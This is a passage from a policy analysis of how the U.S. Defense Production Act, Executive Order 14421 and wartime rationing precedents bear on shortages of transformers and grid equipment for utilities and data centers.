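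A program determination could cover a utility's transformer that serves a data center, because distributing electricity is plainly energy work. The argument under section 101(c) depends on what the transformer does. If it connects a power plant or relieves a congested line, it makes more electricity available. If it only feeds one new customer, it does about as much for the energy supply as a transformer the hyperscaler owns. Many projects do both, because a utility that builds a substation for a data center often enlarges it to serve the surrounding area.

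Some large customers own their substations, while others leave that to the utility. The same machine could therefore be much easier to rate if the utility bought it rather than the customer. An administration that wanted to speed up data centers could rate utilities' orders without issuing any ratings to technology companies. Other utilities waiting for equipment from the same factory would bear much of the delay.

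If the armed forces own and use a data center on a military base, their contractors can rate orders for its transformers as military construction. But the military has offered land on some bases to private AI developers. A company that leases this land to serve ordinary customers does not qualify for a rating just because it is on a base. It would need a link to a military program, such as a contract to provide computing for the Defense Department.

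Even a rated contract for computing wouldn't automatically cover a new building, because a supplier needs separate permission to place rated orders for an expansion. The Defense Secretary could solve this by determining that commercial AI computing is a military program and authorizing its builders to place rated orders. That would be the simplest way to give hyperscalers priority under existing law. Its legal basis would be much stronger if the Pentagon had reserved part of the computing for its own use.

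Ratings are easiest to justify for government laboratories. The nuclear weapons agency can rate orders for its own programs, and its laboratories have some of the country's largest supercomputers. The stopgap funding law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) protects a project to increase the electrical capacity of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The agency could rate orders for transformers for such a project without having to show that they maximize energy supplies.

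Critics think the legal definitions already cover too much. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries. He mainly objects to subsidies, but ratings rest on the same definition. Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the law's energy priorities include renewables. The Energy Department's August order also counts solar and wind as energy. A later president who preferred wind farms to gas plants could therefore use the powers Trump has spread among three departments to get wind farms their transformers first.

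### Ratings issued so far

Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have already rated equipment for a new power project or data center, because there is no full public list of ratings. A utility would also gain little by telling neighboring utilities that it had moved ahead of them in line for equipment.

Officials have used the act for civilian energy before, mostly in emergencies. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, the Clinton and Bush administrations used it to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility close to bankruptcy. After the 2017 hurricanes, rated orders helped restore electrical systems. These cases show that civilian energy can get priority, but they involved fuel and repairs rather than new capacity for growing demand.

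In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) described the grid there as essential to national defense and announced funding under the act, following Trump's April funding determinations for energy. Some of Virginia's many data centers will probably benefit, but the funding doesn't oblige a transformer factory to serve the project first. Officials could also use the same finding about national defense to support a rating.

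Officials have practical reasons to issue ratings sparingly. Ratings can't speed up imported transformers, and at an American factory, a utility's rated order would mostly delay other utilities' orders, and those utilities would soon complain to their governors and members of Congress. The August order also warns of the "significant consequences" of federal intervention in energy markets and allows extra checks on requests for priority in fuel and other energy supplies.

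### Rationing under section 101(c)

The act sets stricter conditions on allocation than on ratings. Before officials control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. These findings can't be required for ordinary ratings, since agencies issue about a thousand a day, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on all Title I powers. Headwaters Wire reports that in Interior's new rule the requirement applies to allocation. The secretary must make the findings in writing, and the president must approve them.

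Section 101(c) may let officials allocate equipment without the president's approval. It allows allocation as well as priority, and it begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", which suggests that the general limit on controlling the civilian market doesn't apply. Officials would need only the two findings about energy, which three secretaries have been able to make since September. In principle, the Energy Secretary could reserve half of a factory's large power transformers for power plants and utilities by finding that the transformers were scarce and that energy projects couldn't reasonably go ahead otherwise.

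A hyperscaler shut out by such an order would probably sue. It could argue that Congress didn't intend to remove its main safeguard for civilian buyers whenever the goods were electrical. The government would answer that "notwithstanding" should be read literally and that section 101(c) has its own safeguards. The government's reading fits the text better, but a court might hesitate to let one secretary ration a whole market on that basis.

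Energy Department Order 544.1B makes sudden rationing unlikely for now. It calls any request for allocations "extraordinary" and requires senior leaders, including the Deputy Secretary where practicable, to take part. But it is an internal rule, so a secretary who wanted to ration transformers could rewrite it.

### The December 11 deadline

Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress moved the date in the stopgap law that funds the government until December 11. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Trump signed it on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

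Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Defense Production Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11. ASA, a trade association, also lists the act among the programs that the law extends, although Smith's list leaves it out. Interior's rule therefore took effect one week before the powers it describes are due to end.

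Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, and usually does so in time. It has let the act lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. Another short lapse would affect energy projects more than the Navy, because officials can also issue military ratings under the Selective Service Act and related laws, while energy ratings depend on section 101(c). Officials would have to stop issuing energy ratings until Congress acted, though orders that factories had already accepted would probably keep their priority.

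### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031, and narrow the powers in Title I. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House Rules Committee (2026) received much the same text in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, which would give the proposal another way through Congress.

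The bill would let a president use the priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict the executive branch. It might restrict energy projects very little, because Interior was still relying on the national energy emergency in December 2026. Presidents can declare emergencies easily, and some have stayed in force for decades. Routine military orders might be harder to fit within the limits, since switchgear for a destroyer doesn't obviously address any emergency, even if a utility's transformer could come under the energy emergency. If such orders didn't qualify, the Navy would have to rely on other laws or on a broadly worded declaration.

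The bill would also delete "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Act" from section 101(c), according to the text on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor. Without those words, the Energy Secretary would have a much weaker argument for allocating transformers outside the general limits on controlling the civilian market. This may be the bill's most important change for anyone worried about a single official rationing grid equipment.

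Those general limits would include a new one-year limit on controlling the general distribution of any material in the civilian market. The president could personally extend a control by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress that national defense required it, for a maximum of about 78 weeks. The average wait for a large power transformer was 128 weeks in 2025, so one ordered on the day rationing began would typically arrive almost a year after it ended, even if rationing lasted the full 78 weeks.

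During those 78 weeks, officials could still use rationing to decide which buyers received finished transformers and who could book new production slots. But a hyperscaler that expected the controls to end on schedule could wait, then bid for whatever slots remained. The time limit would weaken rationing most for equipment with the longest lead times, and less for switchgear, which factories can deliver in under a year.

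The limit doesn't cover ratings on individual orders, which could continue as long as the emergency did. Enough of these ratings could have much the same effect as controlling the market. If officials rated 80 of the 100 transformers a factory makes each year, unrated buyers would have only 20 left to buy, even though no one had formally rationed anything. The bill doesn't specify how many ratings amount to control of a market, so a court might have to decide.

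The bill would at least make it easier for outsiders to see how agencies use the act, by requiring a dashboard of every action they take under it and an annual strategy from each department that uses it. It would also transfer responsibility for coordinating departments' priorities from the president to the White House budget director. If Congress passed these provisions, a utility that lost its place in the queue might be able to find out which department had moved another order ahead of its own.

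## Subsidies, purchase commitments and import limits

Ratings and allocation determine who gets a factory's transformers without increasing the supply. Two other federal powers affect how many transformers American buyers can get. Section 303 of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay for more production, and Executive Order 14421, which President Trump signed in August 2026, lets the Energy Department block some foreign equipment. The administration is now using both, and for the next few years they work against each other.

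### What section 303 allows

The purpose of section 303 is to build or preserve industrial capacity that the national defense needs. Under the text in U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must personally determine three things in writing before officials can sign a contract:

- The item is essential to the national defense.
- American industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without the government's help.
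- The planned action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The president must also notify two congressional committees. If spending on one shortage would exceed $50 million, Congress must authorize it by law. That limit is low for electrical equipment, since the transformer plant that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2026 for Gallman, Mississippi, will cost $528 million. Congress has raised the limit for particular goods, for example to $200 million for radiation-hardened electronics in 2003. The president can waive the findings, the notice and the limit during a national emergency, or by determining that a shortage would severely impair national defense.

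Officials can then buy goods for government use or resale, promise to buy them later, and pay in advance. They can pay to expand a private factory or install government-owned equipment in it. The Energy Department could, for example, buy a drying oven, put it in a transformer plant and later sell it to the plant's owner. The section also covers developing substitutes for scarce materials, which could include helping manufacturers switch from core steel to amorphous metal.

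### Why a promise to buy may persuade a manufacturer

Transformer makers hesitate to expand because a plant takes years to build and demand may collapse before the plant pays for itself. A purchase commitment moves part of that risk to the government.

Suppose a company is considering a $500 million plant that would make 100 large transformers a year. Each sells for $3.5 million and costs $2.5 million in materials and wages, so the plant would earn $100 million a year at full output and recover its cost in five years. If demand collapses after two years and sales fall to 30 units a year, the plant will have earned $350 million after seven years, $150 million less than it cost to build.

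Suppose the government promises to buy up to 40 transformers a year at the market price if nobody else wants them. After the collapse the plant sells 70 a year, and over the seven years it earns $550 million. The company no longer expects to lose money in the bad case, so it has much less reason to wait. If the boom continues, the government buys nothing and spends nothing.

In the bad case, the government spends $700 million and owns 200 transformers. It could keep them as spares for storms or attacks, or sell them. Section 303 normally forbids selling such goods below market price, which stops the government from undercutting the manufacturers it is trying to help.

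A commitment can last no more than ten years from the date officials make it. If the plant takes three years to build, the commitment covers only seven years of production. The Antideficiency Act also forbids agencies to promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so officials would probably have to set aside most of the $700 million at the start, even though they might never spend it.

Large transformers are poorly suited to purchase commitments because utilities order them to their own specifications. The government would have to choose a few standard designs and hope that utilities would accept them. Core steel is a better fit because mills sell it in standard grades, every transformer maker needs it, and nobody has offered to build a second American mill without some assurance of sales.

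### The determinations of 2022 and 2026

President Biden first tried section 303 of the Defense Production Act for transformers. Trump had restricted foreign grid equipment in 2020. Biden revoked that order and turned to the act to get more transformers made at home, according to T&D World's *Trump blocks some foreign made grid equipment in US citing national emergency*. In June 2022 he determined that transformers and grid components were essential to the national defense, along with solar panels, heat pumps and other energy goods.

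The determination under the Defense Production Act made it legal to subsidize transformer plants, but no money for them followed. Two months later, Congress provided $500 million for the act in the Inflation Reduction Act, without reserving any for grid equipment. The Energy Department offered its half to heat pump manufacturers. By 2024 the average wait for a transformer was about 120 weeks, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

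On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations, covering grid equipment, large-scale energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), on grid equipment, covers transformers, power lines, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and protective relays. It also covers core steel, raw materials and manufacturing tools, so officials could use it to fund a steel mill or a drying oven as well as an assembly plant. It attributes the shortage to limited domestic capacity, slow procurement, dependence on foreign suppliers and too little investment.

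The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on large-scale energy projects, is much looser. It treats permitting, site purchases and early-stage financing as "industrial resources," and names financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers as obstacles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* calls it an apparent catch-all for any other project the administration wants to support. It also expects officials to exclude wind and solar, because the determination describes "intermittent" supply as a problem. The determination does not exclude power plants that serve a single customer, so a gas plant for a data center could qualify.

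Both determinations waive the $50 million limit and the requirement to notify Congress, citing the national energy emergency. They don't waive the ten-year limit on commitments or the need for appropriated money, which come from a different part of the section.

In June 2026 the Energy Department also cited the grid determination when it asked whether efficiency standards for distribution transformers, due to take effect in 2029, harm domestic manufacturing and national security (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Stricter standards can require better steel or larger cores, so loosening them might make the supply of steel go further. But utility associations supported the standards and oppose repealing them (Walton, 2026, *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns*). Manufacturers that have started to redesign their products would have to reconsider those plans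 if the standards changed, and some may put off investing until the department decides.

### Where the money has gone

Congress provided far more money this time. The budget law of July 2025 set aside $1 billion for the Defense Production Act, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Republican lawmakers gave no further direction in the statute, to avoid breaking budget rules, but had fossil fuel projects in mind. By October 22, the Energy Department had announced these uses:

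| Project | Energy source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | coal | up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal, Oakland, California | coal | up to $75 million |
| Transmission lines, Virginia and West Virginia | grid | up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | gas | $42 million |
| Delek refinery expansion, Tyler, Texas | oil | not announced |

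The announced amounts total $592 million, with 84 percent going to coal, 8 percent to the grid and 7 percent to gas. None of these projects is a factory for transformers, switchgear or core steel.

Unlike the export terminal, the $425 million for power plants could still ease the shortage a little. A coal plant that stays open already has its generator and step-up transformer, so a utility that keeps it running may not need to wait for new ones.

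The grid money will add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, nearly enough for three of the 100-megawatt data centers in the earlier example. Most of the money will go to Appalachian Power, a utility that expects $40 million to upgrade 14 miles of line. Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reports that the department turned to this money as a Biden-era infrastructure grant ran out. Some of the $50 million may therefore replace older grid funding.

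At most $408 million of the $1 billion remains. The Federation of American Scientists suspects that the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, a rare earths company, may have used some of that $408 million. If Congress extends the act beyond December 11, officials could commit whatever is left to electrical equipment. In the earlier example, though, a purchase commitment for one plant exposed the government to $700 million.

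The 2026 appropriations gave the Energy Department another $375 million specifically to strengthen domestic production of transformers, components and materials. The Federation of American Scientists notes that officials typically can't use such money to carry out the Defense Production Act, because Congress didn't appropriate it for that purpose, though they could use it for planning and analysis. The department can give manufacturers ordinary grants without using the act. If grants covered a quarter of the cost of new plants, $375 million would support $1.5 billion of construction, compared with the roughly $2 billion of transformer projects that Industrial Info Resources counted.

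For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion for the act, nearly 100 times what Congress provided in 2026. But $30 billion of that depends on Congress passing another budget reconciliation law, and the Pentagon would probably spend most of it on weapons supply chains.

### The arguments over subsidy

Grabow, of the Cato Institute, objects that a law for mobilizing industry in wartime has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. The use of the $1 billion partly supports him, since officials relied on broad findings about national defense to fund projects that the administration already favored. Roll Call notes that several of the October announcements came in places with contested congressional races, weeks before the midterm elections. Better goals for the program wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the waivers removed most of the checks in the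 statute.

*Make It in America* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the United States must close its manufacturing gap in the most critical grid components to protect its economy, security and energy supply. The economic argument for subsidizing these components is that a utility's equipment orders don't reflect what a long blackout costs its customers, so manufacturers have too little reason to build spare capacity. The Federation of American Scientists thinks federal support can correct market failures and reduce the risk of building a plant.

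Whether a subsidy adds capacity depends on what companies would have done without it. Hitachi, Hyosung and HD Hyundai are already expanding transformer assembly, so a grant to any of them might pay for a plant it would have built anyway. Private investment has mostly bypassed core steel. The case for subsidy is therefore strongest for steel and weakest for final assembly, although politicians probably find opening assembly plants more attractive.

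### What Executive Order 14421 restricts

The August order could reduce the supply that section 303 is supposed to increase. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most economic sanctions, and does not rely on the Defense Production Act. Some early commentary calls it Executive Order 14420, its original number.

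The order is much narrower than the ban on foreign equipment that news reports often describe. The Energy Secretary can block a purchase, import, transfer or installation only after making two determinations. The first is that the equipment, or a critical component, software or service connected with it, comes from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a covered country. The second is that the transaction creates an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, or some other serious risk to national security. A South Korean transformer, for example, isn't at risk merely because it is foreign. According to *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (Bonner, 2026), the order covers 24 countries under American arms embargoes and sanctions, most significantly China.

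The order applies to equipment for the bulk-power system, which includes transmission lines of 69 kV or more but not local distribution. The listed equipment includes substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, turbines, generators, batteries and inverters (which convert direct current to the alternating current the grid uses). The list does not include the small transformers mounted on poles and pads.

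Data center builders can't assume they are exempt. The typical large site takes power at 138 kV, well above the threshold, and the list includes backup generators and some uninterruptible power supplies. The law firm Pillsbury advises that equipment on the customer's side of the meter may fall under the order, especially if it connects at transmission voltage or supports critical infrastructure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expects significant uncertainty for data center developers trying to build quickly.

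The order also lets the secretary require owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they have already installed, after considering reliability and whether secure replacements exist. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) points out that the order offers no compensation and no relief from federal deadlines that a project misses as a result.

The order covers new purchases "initiated" after August 26 but doesn't define that word. Pillsbury warns that the prohibitions apply regardless of existing contracts, so a utility that ordered a Chinese transformer in 2025 for delivery in 2027 may still be barred from importing or installing it.

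The Energy Department must publish rules by about December 24, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). It could publish a list of approved suppliers, license individual purchases, or prohibit whole classes of equipment.

### How much American buyers depend on China

The United States depends heavily on imported grid equipment, but its dependence on China varies widely by product. Bazilian writes in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian 2026) that the country has historically imported about 80 percent of its large transformers. Most come from allied or neighboring countries, such as South Korea and Mexico. Chinese makers also sell some, and they can be especially useful to buyers in a hurry. JSHP, for example, has delivered 765 kV units in one year.

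Willey says that China makes well over 80 percent of the world's batteries and most power conversion and battery management systems. In the first half of 2026, however, it was only the third-largest supplier of battery storage systems to the United States, behind South Korea and Japan. Country-of-origin figures understate U.S. dependence on China because batteries, inverters and transformers from allied countries often contain Chinese parts.

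How strictly officials treat those parts may matter more than how they treat finished Chinese machines. The order counts an article as foreign-produced if it was not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States, so an American-assembled transformer with a Chinese monitoring device seems to fall outside the ban. Pillsbury still thinks such products could raise concerns. If a Korean transformer lost its approval because of one Chinese relay, the manufacturer would have to find a replacement and possibly retest the unit while the buyer waited.

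### How the order could lengthen the queue

Suppose American buyers together receive 100 large transformers a year and have 250 on order, so a new customer waits 2.5 years. If 5 of the 100 come from Chinese factories and officials bar them, deliveries fall to 95 a year and the wait grows by about seven weeks, or about 14 weeks if 10 come from China. These shares are illustrative, and the extra wait shrinks as other factories expand. A buyer who was counting on a one-year delivery from China faces a much longer delay, because the alternatives might take three years or longer.

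If officials also required utilities to replace 50 Chinese transformers already in service, the queue would grow to 300 orders. At 95 deliveries a year, the wait would be eight months longer than before officials issued the order.

Uncertainty alone can slow projects. Trump's May 2020 order prohibited purchases immediately but left unclear which ones were illegal, and projectfinance.law's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* notes that officials never fully implemented it. POWER Magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security* reported "crippling uncertainty" among buyers that October, when the Department of Energy had already missed its deadline for rules. Buyers facing similar uncertainty now could postpone orders. They could also reserve production slots with two suppliers in case one loses approval, which would lengthen the queue for everyone.

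The order may encourage domestic factories in the long run. Excluding Chinese competitors eases manufacturers' worry about cheaper imports, at no cost to the budget. But it offers less protection than a purchase commitment, since Korean and Mexican factories could still undercut an American plant.

The order could also make the military compete more directly with private buyers. By late February 2027, the Energy Department must recommend changes to federal purchasing rules to favor American-made energy equipment. A Navy shipyard that now buys an imported transformer might then have to buy from an American factory, where a priority rating would let it move ahead of utilities and data centers.

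### The security case and the industry's objections

The White House says it issued the order because foreign equipment might contain hidden digital access that lets another government disrupt the grid, and because a country that relies on foreign suppliers could lose them in a trade conflict or war. Both risks grow as data centers and defense factories use more electricity. Derentz, of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, calls critical energy infrastructure a "soft underbelly" of liberal democracies. He recalls that federal officials once seized and examined a Chinese-built transformer.

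*White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (Greig, 2026) connects the order with recent attacks on infrastructure, including cyberattacks on water utilities in at least 12 states in July. These attacks show that hostile groups want to disrupt American utilities. They are weaker evidence about the risk of equipment from particular countries, because federal investigators described attacks on internet-exposed systems, which can be vulnerable regardless of where they were made.

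Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that companies supported securing the grid but wanted limits to depend on what equipment does rather than where it comes from. Bonner's anonymous sources in the battery storage industry agreed, and many public comments asked the department to build on NERC's existing cybersecurity standards. A transformer's core and coils have no software to hack. The risk comes from electronics such as monitoring devices and controls, which utilities can often isolate or replace without scrapping the whole transformer.

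But inspection can't settle everything. An inverter that passes inspection may later receive a software update from its manufacturer, and a Chinese company may be unable to refuse an instruction from its government. Country of origin is therefore a reasonable criterion for such equipment. It makes less sense for a passive transformer, where the main danger is losing the supplier. Barring Chinese transformers before other factories can replace them would cause that loss immediately, although Washington would control the timing.

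A narrow rule could avoid most of the cost. One expert told Deseret News (2026) that electricity rates wouldn't rise if officials focused on the inverters that control wind, solar and batteries, most of which are outside utilities' own systems. The Federal Communications Commission had already restricted foreign-made connected inverters in July. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* think complying with the August order could make projects slower and more expensive. Delays and higher costs are most likely if the department's rules cover large transformers and turbines, for which buyers have the fewest alternatives.

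## How past rationing of scarce materials worked

Subsidized factories take years to deliver, so a government that wants a faster change in who gets transformers has to divide what existing factories make. American officials have done this with steel, oil, natural gas and drug makers' factory time. Most experience with outright rationing is old. According to the Defense Department, nobody has invoked the Defense Production Act's allocation power since 1974, though it still underlies a program for borrowing airliners in wartime (Nicastro 2024). The more recent cases involve compulsory sales or priority for particular orders.

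### When everyone had a top rating, 1940–42

The government began giving military orders priority ratings in the summer of 1940. Ratings had three letters, A, B and C, each with ten steps, and a factory had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), officials gave A-1 to nearly everything because they risked blame if an order they had rated low arrived late, and contractors also chose A-1 when they rated their own orders to suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten finer grades, A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added AA and AAA above them.

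A priority rating stops guaranteeing prompt delivery once rated orders exceed a factory's output. Officials created new grades, such as AA, for the most urgent orders, but these helped only until other offices gave their own orders the same grade.

After Pearl Harbor, orders far exceeded what factories could make. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war within six months, and the services placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942. That was more than the economy's total output in its best previous year. The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942 to run the war economy, let the Army and Navy assign priority ratings to their own orders without tying the number of ratings to the amount of metal available. Manufacturers called a high rating a "hunting license" because it let them look for steel but did not guarantee they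 would get any.

*Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history (1946), reports that scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines closed for short periods in the summer and fall of 1942 because materials ran out. Some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months, while builders of escort vessels needed steel at once to fight German submarines. Railroads, farm equipment makers and builders of workers' housing lost out to the military, and urgent military programs lost out to less urgent ones with the same rating. *General Priorities Program*, from the official history of the atomic bomb project, records that even that project reached an AA-1 rating only by July 1944, after several increases, and that it also relied on directives that overrode ratings.

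The services had ordered more than the country could make, so better ratings couldn't solve the problem. Under pressure from the Board, the Army cut its supply program for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what factories produced that year. The cuts came only after a long fight, because few supply officers knew or cared much about any program but their own.

### The building ban, 1942–45

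The Board could also ban products and projects outright. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, notes that the last civilian car left the production line on February 10, 1942. The car industry had used 80 percent of the country's rubber and 13 percent of its copper. During the war the Board issued about 400 orders banning the use of scarce materials in particular goods, such as chrome on baby carriages.

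In April 1942 the War Production Board extended this approach to construction. Order L-41 required people to get the Board's permission before starting all but very small building projects. At first, the most they could spend without permission was $500 a year on a house, $1,000 on a farm and $5,000 on most commercial and industrial buildings. Most of the burden fell on families, shopkeepers and local governments. The Board revoked the order in October 1945, two months after Japan's surrender, when steel and lumber no longer had to go to the war first.

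L-41 was fairly simple to run. Officials could refuse permission for a movie theater without knowing how much copper it would contain, and a builder couldn't easily put one up in secret. Its weakness was that projects requested by the armed services got automatic approval, although the Board's planners warned in March, May and June 1942 that the country was already building more war factories than it could possibly use. Builders used scarce steel on plants that the country could not supply with workers or raw materials. Starts on new factories fell sharply after the middle of the year, but more because of shortages and argument than because of the Board's formal powers.

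### The Controlled Materials Plan, 1943–45

The Board first tried to replace ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, under which thousands of manufacturers reported their orders and stocks and the Board told each plant how much metal it could buy. The Board had too few staff to do this well, and many manufacturers didn't know which products their parts would end up in. *Raw Materials Distribution*, a January 1943 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, complained that nobody had yet found a way to collect the facts about material needs.

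Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the War Production Board in September 1942, brought together Army officers, car industry engineers and British steel officials and worked out a compromise, the Controlled Materials Plan. It rationed only a few metals. The Board's *General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (1942) listed them as carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, in specified shapes. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July.

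Each quarter, agencies such as the Navy told the Board how much of each metal their programs needed. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen of these claimant agencies, including an Office of Civilian Supply that represented civilian needs. The Board compared the total with the mills' expected output and gave each agency a fixed amount. The Navy then divided its share among shipyards, using allotment numbers that worked like ration tickets. A shipyard passed some of its allotment to its switchgear maker, which passed some to its own suppliers, and so on until an order for metal reached the mill with an allotment number. Cheating was a crime, with the same maximum penalty as under the Defense Production Act.

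Suppose the Navy asks for 1,000 tons of copper and gets 850. It has to drop or postpone something, and it can't avoid that by calling more of its orders urgent. A priority rating gives its holder a place in line but doesn't limit how many others can hold one, whereas the Board could keep its total allotments close to what the mills would produce.

Agencies still exaggerated their needs. For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, when the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, partly to push the mills to produce more, and the agencies passed on only 15.9 million to their contractors. The office that distributed aluminum to aircraft makers kept what amounted to two sets of books for a time, so it could claim more metal than it needed.

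Landon-Lane and Rockoff dispute historians' long-held view that the plan rescued war production, and the judgment in *Full Tide of War* that the record of the wartime controls was an "extraordinary success." Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum in October, and both then fell because orders declined. Agencies and contractors would not have left so many allotments unused if metal had still been very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also see the plan as a retreat from central control, since the Board stopped deciding what each plant received. They compare the growth in output to a gold rush and attribute it mainly to new factories, experience and generous contracts.

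Their evidence makes it unlikely that the plan greatly increased total output. It is less useful for judging whether the most urgent goods came first, because their index counts a tank that the Army won't ship for two years the same as a landing craft it needs next month. The plan probably helped by making agencies choose among their own programs, but the cuts of 1942 had already achieved much of the same effect. The Board kept the plan until the war ended and military orders collapsed.

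### Turbines for ships or for power plants

Turbines were harder to ration than steel plate, because plate from one mill can replace plate from another. Warships and power plants needed similar forgings and blade steel, and companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse built turbines for both. In 1941 utilities added about 600,000 kilowatts less generating capacity than they had planned, partly because turbine makers were busy with other orders.

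The Board seems to have had no formula for comparing a ship's turbine with a power plant's. It mostly reduced the number of planned power plants first, then scheduled the ships' equipment in detail. Kroneberg (1945) describes the first step in California, Arizona and Nevada, where war industries were expected to add about a million kilowatts of demand. In 1942 officials from the Board's power branch met the utilities' executives, who agreed to postpone 715,000 kilowatts of planned generating capacity and run their systems as one. By early 1945 the region had met the new demand with only 550,000 kilowatts of added capacity.

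Utilities coped with shortages by getting more out of the equipment they had. Setting clocks an hour ahead all year cut peak demand by roughly 10 percent. Fans let existing transformers carry a quarter to a third more power, with somewhat less steady voltage. Southern California Edison had kept one spare for every three transformers at its large substations, so it combined spares from different sites into new working sets. It also replaced lightly loaded transformers with smaller ones and moved the larger units to where they were needed.

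Late in 1942 the government requisitioned two 42,500-kilowatt turbine generators from the company's Long Beach plant and sent them to an ally that had lost a large power station. To replace them, the Board's staff found an 80,000-kilowatt machine that a manufacturer had just started building for a Midwestern utility whose expansion had been canceled. It was designed for steam at more than twice Long Beach's pressure, so the manufacturer enlarged the steam inlets. Engineers assembled other parts from leftovers, and the new unit was running about ten months after the government requisitioned the first of the old ones.

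The scale of shipbuilding helps explain why power plants waited. *War Production in 1944*, the Board's report, lists 1,636 ship turbines built that year, with a combined 18 million horsepower. That is about 13 million kilowatts, or nearly 19 times the capacity the three states had postponed.

The Controlled Materials Plan allocated metal for land turbines and warship turbines through different channels. The War Production Board's *Official CMP Class B Product List* (1942) included turbines and turbine generators for use on land, and makers of Class B products applied directly to the Board for metal. Military contractors generally got theirs through the service that had hired them. The Board's civilian staff therefore had more control over metal for power plants than over metal for warships.

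But a turbine maker with enough steel could still build the wrong turbine first. A component factory with too many AA-1 orders filled them by date, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment a year before a ship's launch while the Army waited. In February 1943 the Board issued General Scheduling Order M-293. Makers of the scarcest components could accept only orders the Board had approved, and the Board approved delivery schedules for some other components. Officials could also move an order to a less busy factory or freeze a schedule so that no expediter could change it.

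The War Production Board's Order M-293 is the closest American precedent for rationing custom-built electrical equipment. It helped with ball bearings and ship motors, but it required a lot of information. The Board later tried to link each component to the ship or tank it would go into, then simplified the procedure in early 1944 because the paperwork was unmanageable. Priority ratings remained inflated where M-293 didn't apply. Almost 90 percent of electric motor orders in 1944 carried the same AA-1 priority rating, so makers filled them by date unless the Board intervened.

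*War Production in 1944* reports no important shortage of electricity that year, but small distribution transformers and meters were scarce, and officials had to limit new connections somewhat. They gave preference to dairies and other food-producing farms, and utilities connected about 125,000 farms.

### The Korean War, 1950–53

The Defense Production Act revived these controls after North Korea invaded the South. Levin notes that presidents used the act most often from 1950 to 1953. In September 1950 the Commerce Department set up the National Production Authority to distribute scarce materials, and in July 1951 it brought back the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminum. Many of the officials and customers involved had used the plan a few years earlier, so it could start faster than in 1942.

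In October 1950, long before the metal allotments were ready, the Authority banned new buildings for amusement and recreation, such as bowling alleys, racetracks and nightclubs. Early in 1951 it began requiring permission for stores, offices and other commercial buildings, but the country had no general building ban like L-41. The Authority also stopped companies from making color television sets, which were just coming onto the market, and carmakers got less metal than they wanted.

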